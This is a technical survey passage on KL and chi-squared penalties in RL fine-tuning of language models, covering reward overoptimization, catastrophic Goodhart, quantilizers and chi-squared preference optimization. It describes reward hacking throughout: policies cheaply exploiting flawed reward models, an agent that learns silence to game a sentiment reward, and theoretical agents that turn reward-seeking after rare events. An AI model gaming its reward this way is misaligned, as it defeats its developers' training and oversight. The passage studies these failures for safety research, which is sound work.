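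For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO, then combined more than ten of them by training one model solely to minimize its reverse KL to each. DeepSeek calculated this divergence over every possible next token instead of only the sampled one, because single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable.

A published formula alone doesn't show which penalty a project used. The objective in *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that use tools, includes a k3 term, but its table of settings gives β as 0.0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises developers to report the estimator and its placement, and to put KL in the reward until software libraries correct the loss. Its warning that k3 in the loss "barely regularizes" is too strong as a general claim. For policy A, k3 in the loss pushes "table" back nearly twice as hard as a true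 reverse KL penalty with the same β.

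## How can a policy exploit a flawed reward at little KL cost?

Suppose a reference policy takes a certain action once in ten billion times, and training raises its probability to 1% while scaling every other action down in proportion. The reverse KL between the two policies is then about 0.17 nats, the forward KL is about 0.01 nats, and the χ² divergence is about 500,000. If the reward model gives the action far too high a reward, neither KL penalty does much to prevent this increase.

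### Why a rare new behavior is cheap

Let q be the action's probability under the reference and p its new probability. Then

reverse KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

forward KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The action has become a hundred million times more likely, but reverse KL takes the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 18.4. It then multiplies the logarithm by the policy's 1% probability of taking the action, giving 0.184. The second term subtracts 0.010.

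Forward KL is only about −log(0.99), or 0.01, because the reference almost never takes this action and the probability of everything else drops by just 1%. χ² is huge because it squares the ratio of the two probabilities, and the square is so large that the result stays huge even when weighted by one in ten billion. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities, with p always at 1%.

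| Probability under the reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.49 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.174 | 0.010 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.25 | 0.010 | 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

At β = 0.1, the reward gained by raising the action's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1% offsets the reverse KL penalty if the action scores 1.74 points more than the policy's other actions. The required difference is 0.10 points under forward KL and five million under χ².

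Whether a 1% rate is tolerable depends on the action. Rude answers 1% of the time are a nuisance, but an agent that deletes a database in 1% of sessions is unusable.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, formalize this arithmetic as a theorem. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They show that what a policy can gain at a small reverse KL depends on the tail of the reward, meaning how quickly high values become rare under the reference.

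A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

For a heavy-tailed proxy reward, Kwa and colleagues build the exploiting policy as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative odds.
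3. Scale down all other responses in proportion.

The favored responses each earn a reward above the threshold t and together appear a fraction c/t of the time, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the probability that a response from the reference policy earns more than t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

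Two made-up rewards show the difference. Under the reference policy, the first reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and the second exceeds t with probability e^(−t), which is a light tail. The target gain c is 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |
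| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the average reward rises by about 15 in every row while the KL falls almost to zero. A target of 10,000 would also work with a higher threshold. With the light tail, a gain of 10 requires a KL of about 10 nats each time.

A large gain in reward at a small KL may bring no gain in true utility. A second theorem shows that if the true utility V is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL is small. If V is normally distributed, a KL of K nats can raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. In the table's second row, that limit is 0.024 standard deviations, so nearly all of the reward gain of 15 is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

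Light tails give a much better result if the error is also independent of the utility. The factor exp(U/β) in the reverse KL optimum equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy selects for true utility exactly as if the reward had no error. As β falls, the average utility rises without limit, provided that utility itself has no upper limit. (The tails have to shrink faster than exponentially for an optimum to exist at every β, which is slightly more than the theorem assumes.)

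These tail effects also occur without KL regularization. Kwa and colleagues find a similar split when they model optimization as keeping only responses above a proxy threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed error does little harm, but power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's makes the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

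The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum because the normalizing constant Z is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL would more likely grow together, in which case utility could grow too. Training also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it, and a response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will not be sampled by chance. If one were, its enormous reward should be visible in the training logs.

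A bounded reward rules out the unbounded gain but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the tails of the reward distributions were consistent with light-tailed error.

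Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward. Its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats, because the Llama model gave that sequence a probability of about e^(−1340). If the reward were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the mean reward by about five standard deviations.

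Later measurements are consistent with this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a competition problem and found that the upper tails of the rewards fit a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report heavy tails on some of 500 prompts, but their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum.

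All these samples are far too small to rule out the danger. An action with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would probably not appear in 30,000 draws, or even in 30 million. The measurements are also of the reward, not its error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

To test heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues raised a proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties, which are related to χ², the score stayed much more stable. However, raising the reward to a power also changed its scale. The eighth power turns a reward of 3 into 6,561, so with β fixed at 1, the penalty became much weaker relative to the reward.

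The second test left the reward unmodified but made it easier to exploit by feeding the policy's tokens directly into the reward model without the prompt, so the tokens did not have to form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. A reward model whose scores appear light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce extreme scores once a policy is optimized against it.

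### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy separately with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

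The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks.

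In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance. It made training settle at a smaller distance, as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL alone doesn't measure how hard a method has optimized. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behavior greatly and add little KL.

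Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL.

The newest follow-up asks how much KL a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward is at most

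σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more KL cannot raise the bound. Each tenfold increase in data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two, though √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. A fit proportional to √M was much worse. The experiment chose among 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training a policy, and a pool of that size almost never contains a one-in-ten-billion response. Its smooth curves therefore provide little evidence about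 the exploits in the theorem on heavy tails.

If real reward models have light tails, Kwa and colleagues' theorem seems to imply that overoptimization should not occur. They suspect that the theorem's independence assumption fails because responses with large errors also tend to have low utility. One example is gibberish that a reward model scores highly.

The independence assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed utility whose error is normal, with a standard deviation of 2, for middling responses (those within one standard deviation of the average) and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Even so, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors. (They give the limiting utility as 0. It is actually 1, but either way it stops rising.)

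Hsu and colleagues' experiments confirm that a policy can exploit a flawed reward even when the reward has no heavy tails. Their proxy rewards were bounded, but accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions under best-of-n often rose at first and then fell as n approached 1,024.

### When the reference is only an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy can be trusted. In RLHF, the reference is a model trained to imitate people's writing, and a policy can stay close to that model in KL divergence while doing things no person would do.

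A small KL from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small KL from the person, even when the imitator is close to the person, because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a person never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The KL from the person to the imitator, which imitation training minimizes, is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person.

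Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap is widest for simple behavior in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the person's behavior, giving a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The argument has four steps:

1. For every program in the mix, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens, and then pursues the highest reward.
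2. If E has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the variant from the original, so their relative weights stay where the prior put them.
3. If the variant needs k extra bits of code, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ when E happens.
4. A policy that waits for E and then switches to that behavior pays at most k log 2 nats, or about 14 nats for 20 bits.

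The policy incurs this KL penalty only once, no matter how long it continues afterward. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They also show that total variation would be worse than KL, even with a perfect imitation of the person, because it lets the policy shift probability directly to the actions with the highest expected reward.

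Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the reference and part of the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. Earlier attempts with an ordinary penalty had failed because the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a good strategy or was prevented by it from learning. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

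With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Short turns also fit more rewards into the 256-token limit. The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

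With the same KL budget spread over a longer conversation, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The total KL over an episode is therefore a better guide to how far a policy can stray than the average KL per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior that Mixtral readily continued, as the argument predicts. But the theory also requires that seeking reward be simple in general, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. A KL divergence of ten nats is enough to guarantee an outcome that the reference would produce once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher this silent, but they did not check Mixtral's training data. The theorem itself concerns an imitator that no computer could run. Like Kwa and colleagues'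 theorem, it shows what a KL limit permits but does not show that training will produce it.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a request for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so a policy's KL from the person is at most its KL from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

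### When the reference is too confident

A reference can also fail by ruling out too much. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error while staying close to a policy copied from an expert. The copied policy is a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each movement. In situations the expert never encountered, the standard deviation collapsed toward zero, so the policy was most confident where it had no demonstrations to learn from.

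For one-dimensional normal distributions, where the policy has mean m and standard deviation s, and the reference has m₀ and s₀, reverse KL is

log(s₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²)/(2s₀²) − ½

Suppose s is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5. The KL is 1.6 nats when s₀ is 0.5, 51 nats when it is 0.05 and about 1,300 nats when it is 0.01. For a given gap between an action and the reference's mean, the pull toward that mean is proportional to 1/s₀², so it is 2,500 times stronger when s₀ is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the robot toward a movement that is only the network's guess.

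To confirm the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's means and varied only its variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger KL values, larger gradients and worse performance. In a harder test, a simulated hand had to open a door. All the references had the same means, and taking the mean action succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Imposing a minimum variance of about 0.01 on the neural networks did not solve the problem.

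This remedy conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' advice. Rudner and colleagues want a reference that permits many actions in unfamiliar situations so that the robot can explore, but Cohen and colleagues warn that a capable agent can exploit that permissiveness. The door task has a reliable reward, because the door either opens or it doesn't, so exploration can only help the robot find a way to open it. With a flawed reward, the same freedom lets the policy search for reward errors in situations where neither the reference nor the reward model has any data.

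## Does a chi-squared penalty prevent more reward hacking than KL?

A χ² penalty protects better than KL against reward errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The advantage is largest when developers train the reward model once and never correct it. In that setting, χ² limits how much the reward model's average error can grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

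### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

Let Δ(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error under the reference, so that ε² = E_ref[Δ²]. Training on the reference's responses can make ε small, but what matters is the average error on the new policy's responses. Weighting each error by the density ratio u turns the reference's average into the policy's, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

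E_π[Δ] = E_ref[u Δ] ≤ √E_ref[u²] · √E_ref[Δ²] = ε √(1 + 2χ²)

The last step expands the square in the definition of χ² and uses the fact that u averages to 1 under the reference. Theorists call 1 + 2χ² the policy's coverage coefficient, C. It equals the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, so a lower C means the reference covers the policy better. A copy of the reference has C = 1. If the reference is correct a fraction p of the time, a policy that gives only the reference's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, has C = 1/p.

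For policy A in the cat example, the average error can be at most 1.19 times ε. For the policy that raised an action's probability from one in ten billion to 1%, the limit is 1,000 times ε, and the error reaches it if the reward model is wrong only about that action. That policy's reverse KL is only 0.17 nats, so a small KL doesn't keep the error near ε.

No method can avoid this dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method and any coverage C ≥ 16 that the reference allows, there is a case where the method falls short of a policy with that coverage by at least ¼ε√C.

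A χ² penalty comes close to this limit because it grows faster than the possible error. The reward model can overrate a policy by at most ε√C, while the penalty is β(C − 1)/2. However far the policy moves, the overrating exceeds the penalty by at most ε²/(2β) + β/2. It follows that the optimal χ² policy falls short of any other policy, in true reward, by at most

ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

where C is the other policy's coverage. The first term is the reward model's error about the other policy, the second is the cost of the penalty, and the third is the remaining overoptimization. Setting β = ε/√C makes the total 2ε√C, which is within a factor of eight of the limit.

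For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, the reference is correct 10% of the time, and ε is 0.05. A policy that gave only correct answers would have C = 10, so with the right β the χ² policy is correct at least 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning theorists call this approach pessimism because it treats poorly covered responses as if they might be worse than they look.

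### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method called χ²-preference optimization (χPO). Like DPO, it learns directly from human comparisons. Because DPO's derivation fails for χ² alone, they penalize the sum of χ² and reverse KL. The combined function is f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its slope is u + log u. The loss is DPO's with this slope in place of the logarithm:

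−log σ(β φ(u_w) − β φ(u_l)), where φ(z) = z + log z

Here u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. (The method also clips the difference inside σ to twice the maximum reward, R_max, in either direction.)

The extra z makes training stop much sooner. Suppose β is 0.1, people's choices imply that the preferred response is one point better, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. DPO then matches those choices only when the preferred response is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, while χPO matches them when it is 8.8 times as likely.

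If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the mixed χ² and KL penalty caps density ratios at 1 + R_max/β, as χ² alone does, while KL alone would allow ratios up to exp(R_max/β). The KL part keeps every ratio above exp(−R_max/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that any positive KL weight no larger than the χ² weight gives the same guarantee.

That guarantee depends on single-policy coverage. To come within a given gap of a good policy, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's C divided by the square of the gap. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if that policy is undesirable.

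The guarantee has several conditions:

- The constant grows exponentially with R_max. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people nearly always choose the better of two very different responses, so their choices reveal little about the size of a large gap.
- The best β depends on the coverage of the policy to be matched, which developers don't know. A default choice gives a weaker bound, proportional to C instead of √C.
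- People's choices must fit the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be circular, no method can guarantee good results from single-policy coverage alone, however many comparisons it has.

### An example with a wrong reward

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. For n = 10, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time, a worthless response 40% of the time and two rare responses 5% of the time each. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model only has to learn which is which. There is a 12% chance that neither appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then swap their values. The table applies the formulas for the optimal policies to the case where it does.

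| Policy | Safe | Rare and good | Rare and overrated | Worthless | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.364 |
| DPO, best β (0.56) | 0.620 | 0.025 | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.335 |
| χPO, best β (0.14) | 0.731 | 0.008 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.373 |

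At β = 0.1, DPO gives the overrated response 94% of the time, while χPO still gives the safe one most of the time. Tuning β for each method removes most of the difference, but χPO's relative advantage remains large when n is bigger and the rare responses are rarer. At n = 1,000, the best DPO policy averages 0.470 and the best χPO policy 0.497, so DPO loses about ten times as much compared with always giving the safe response. Neither loss is severe, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

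### Results on language models

The same researchers trained Pythia-1b, a language model with one billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
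| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the usual setup, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods performed about equally well. χPO held up much better when training ran longer or β was ten times smaller. Some of this robustness comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β. The experiment shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

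Developers can also apply a χ² penalty without training. Huang, Block and colleagues draw responses from the reference and accept each with probability proportional to its density ratio under the χ² optimum. That ratio is never far above R_max/β, so a number of draws roughly proportional to R_max/β is enough. The same procedure for the KL optimum can take exp(R_max/β) draws.

The researchers compared their χ² method with best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%, within its margin of error. With a better reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many differences on other tasks were not statistically significant.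 The comparison also favored the χ² method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-n.

### Quantilizers and density-ratio caps

A hard cap on the density ratio is stricter than χ². Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one with the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

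A q-quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the 10% of the reference distribution with the highest proxy reward. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's cost bound. Suppose the proxy omits some cost that is never negative and averages k under the reference. A quantilizer makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, so its average cost is at most k/q. For example, if the reference deletes a database in one session per million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one per 10,000, however highly the proxy scores deletion.

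When the designer knows only the average cost, the quantilizer's guarantee is the best possible. In the worst case, the entire cost falls on the action with the highest density ratio, so the only protection is to cap that ratio. Among all policies within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward.

The right distance therefore depends on what the designer knows about the errors. The table gives the limit on a policy's average error for three kinds of knowledge. In the last row, t is any positive number.

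| Known under the reference | Distance to limit | Largest average error under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Highest density ratio | E_ref[Δ] × highest ratio |
| Root-mean-square error, ε | χ² | ε √(1 + 2χ²) |
| Average of e^(tΔ) | Reverse KL | (KL + log E_ref[e^(tΔ)])/t |

KL gives a useful bound only if very large errors are extremely rare, which is the light-tailed case in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. A cap on the probability ratio requires the least knowledge about errors, but it also limits what the policy can achieve. If the reference does a task properly once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs q to be about one in a million to do it reliably. At that q, it could also take a catastrophic action every time, even if the reference takes that action only once in a million attempts.

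*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects limits on the amount of optimization for this kind of reason, arguing that they restrict all of an agent's planning and reduce performance too much. The guarantee also has to apply to whole sequences of actions, because the changes allowed at each step multiply. An agent that doubles the probability of each of 20 actions can make the whole sequence about a million times more likely.

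Carey shows that the bound on hidden harm weakens when the proxy can also omit benefits. Hidden benefits may offset hidden harms in the reference's ordinary behavior, so a low average no longer means that the harms are small. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the reference is the safest choice.

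His experiments gave mixed results. He collected human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, trained quantilizers to imitate those with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with ordinary reinforcement learning agents. The agents all exploited the proxy. One, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true rewards than these agents on all three tasks, but only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, which a trained network only approximates.

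A quantilizer also relies on a reference that is safe on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this reference to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly picked apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it, but it is still unclear where such a heap would come from.

### What a χ² penalty costs

The limits that suppress rare errors also suppress rare good answers. If the reward model's guess in the four-response example is correct, DPO at β = 0.1 scores 0.968 and χPO only 0.620. Averaged over a correct and a wrong guess, DPO scores 0.500 and χPO 0.492, so χPO does not raise the average here. It reduces the loss when the guess is wrong but also the gain when the guess is correct, which is worthwhile if designers care more about avoiding failures than about gaining from lucky guesses.

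Errors on common responses also remain a problem. Suppose the reference copies whole sentences 20% of the time and the reward model overrates copying. A policy that always copies, keeping the reference's proportions among copied responses, has a coverage coefficient of 5 and a χ² of 2. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, so a reward advantage of slightly more than 0.25 for copying outweighs it. The transfer bound doesn't rule this out, because an error on a fifth of the reference's responses makes ε large.

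For long responses, the bound soon becomes too loose to use. The coverage coefficient C is at least e raised to the reverse KL, so a policy 10 nats from its reference has a C of at least 22,000. The bound then allows an average error of 148ε or more. Even small changes to each token multiply over a long response. If each token has a coverage coefficient of 1.05, a 500-token response has one of about 40 billion, even though its reverse KL may be only about 12 nats. Ordinary RLHF, such as Ziegler and colleagues' run with a 10-nat target, can easily make the χ² bound uninformative.

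χ² is also hard to estimate from samples. Under the policy that takes a one-in-ten-billion action 1% of the time, that action has a density ratio of 100 million and every other action has a ratio of 0.99. A batch of 100 samples misses the rare action 37% of the time, and the χ² estimate is then close to zero. If the batch includes the action, the estimate is at least 500,000. KL estimates vary far less because they use the logarithm of the ratio. χPO avoids sampling from the policy by training on a fixed set of comparisons, and its clipping limits the effect of extreme ratios.

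Once a pure χ² penalty has reduced a response's probability to zero, the policy's own samples can't show that the reward model underrated it. The KL term in χPO prevents exact zeros, but the probability may still be too small for the response ever to be sampled.

### When KL is enough

With a fixed dataset, a KL penalty can achieve a similar guarantee if the reward estimates are pessimistic. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward and then use the usual KL formula. In the simplest setting, the allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of how often the response is expected to appear in the data. Both rare responses in the four-response example would lose a lot of estimated reward, so the policy would favor the safe response.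 The method needs data in proportion to the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, which is defined here by that policy's highest density ratio when there are few possible responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under KL.

Zhao and colleagues find that χ² requires neither pessimistic estimates nor good coverage. Simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits supported this. Coverage affected the results under KL and made little difference under χ² once there was enough data. But Zhao and colleagues measure each policy's shortfall on its own penalized objective. A χ² policy can score perfectly on that measure and still earn little reward, because its target is closer to the reference. At the same β in the three-response example, the χ² optimum had a much lower average reward than the reverse KL optimum, so if the reward is accurate,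 the χ² target is just easier to reach.

The case for KL is stronger when people keep rating new responses during training. If a policy starts to favor an overrated response, raters see it and the next reward model can correct its score. In the four-response example, the overrated response would make up 94% of the DPO policy's samples, compared with 26% for χPO, so raters would discover the error sooner with DPO.

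Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of correction works for a broad class of f-divergences. In each round of their first algorithm, a person compares one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The algorithm then refits the reward model and adds a bonus for uncertainty, the opposite of pessimism, so that the policy tries responses whose reward is uncertain. The total shortfall over T rounds grows as log T, so it is only about twice as large after a million rounds as after a thousand. This rate holds for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the mixture of χ² and KL. The proof excludes pure χ² and total variation, whose optimal policies can drop responses entirely.

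The divergences differ in the constant that multiplies log T. It reflects how much a response's density ratio changes, in percentage terms, when its reward changes slightly. The formula is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over all responses and all the rewards under consideration, where f″ is the second derivative of f:

- For reverse KL, it is exactly 1.
- For the mixture, which Wu and colleagues define without the ½, it is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2u). This is below 1, but close to 1 if any response has nearly disappeared.
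- For forward KL, it is the largest density ratio. In the three-response example, that ratio was 85.

The theoretical advantage of adding χ² can thus be very small, while the bound for forward KL can be far worse. In simulations with ten possible responses, however, the mixture had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL. Wu and colleagues also tested a second algorithm, which samples more often where the density ratio is most sensitive to the reward. It did better than the first, and sampling from the current best policy was also competitive. They did not test language models, and they measured the shortfall for each divergence on its own penalized objective.

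These results assume that raters' choices reflect the true reward and that the reward model can represent it. They also measure only the total shortfall, which a few very bad responses early in training hardly change. That is acceptable when raters read drafts before anyone uses them, but an agent that deletes a database does the damage before anyone can give feedback. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add that collecting new feedback is often too expensive to be practical.

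## Should distance be measured on actions or on the states they lead to?

The bounds that favor χ² apply to whichever two distributions the designer chooses to compare. When an agent takes many actions in a row, comparing only the actions can miss large changes in the states they lead to. In simulations, penalties on the states an agent visits have usually preserved the true reward better than penalties on its actions, but few studies have tested this directly on language-model agents.

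### Occupancy measures

In an occupancy measure, the discounted record of a policy's visits, step t has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The formula is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[Σ γᵗ · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1, so any f-divergence can compare two occupancy measures. Summing the values over all actions in each state gives a state-only version.

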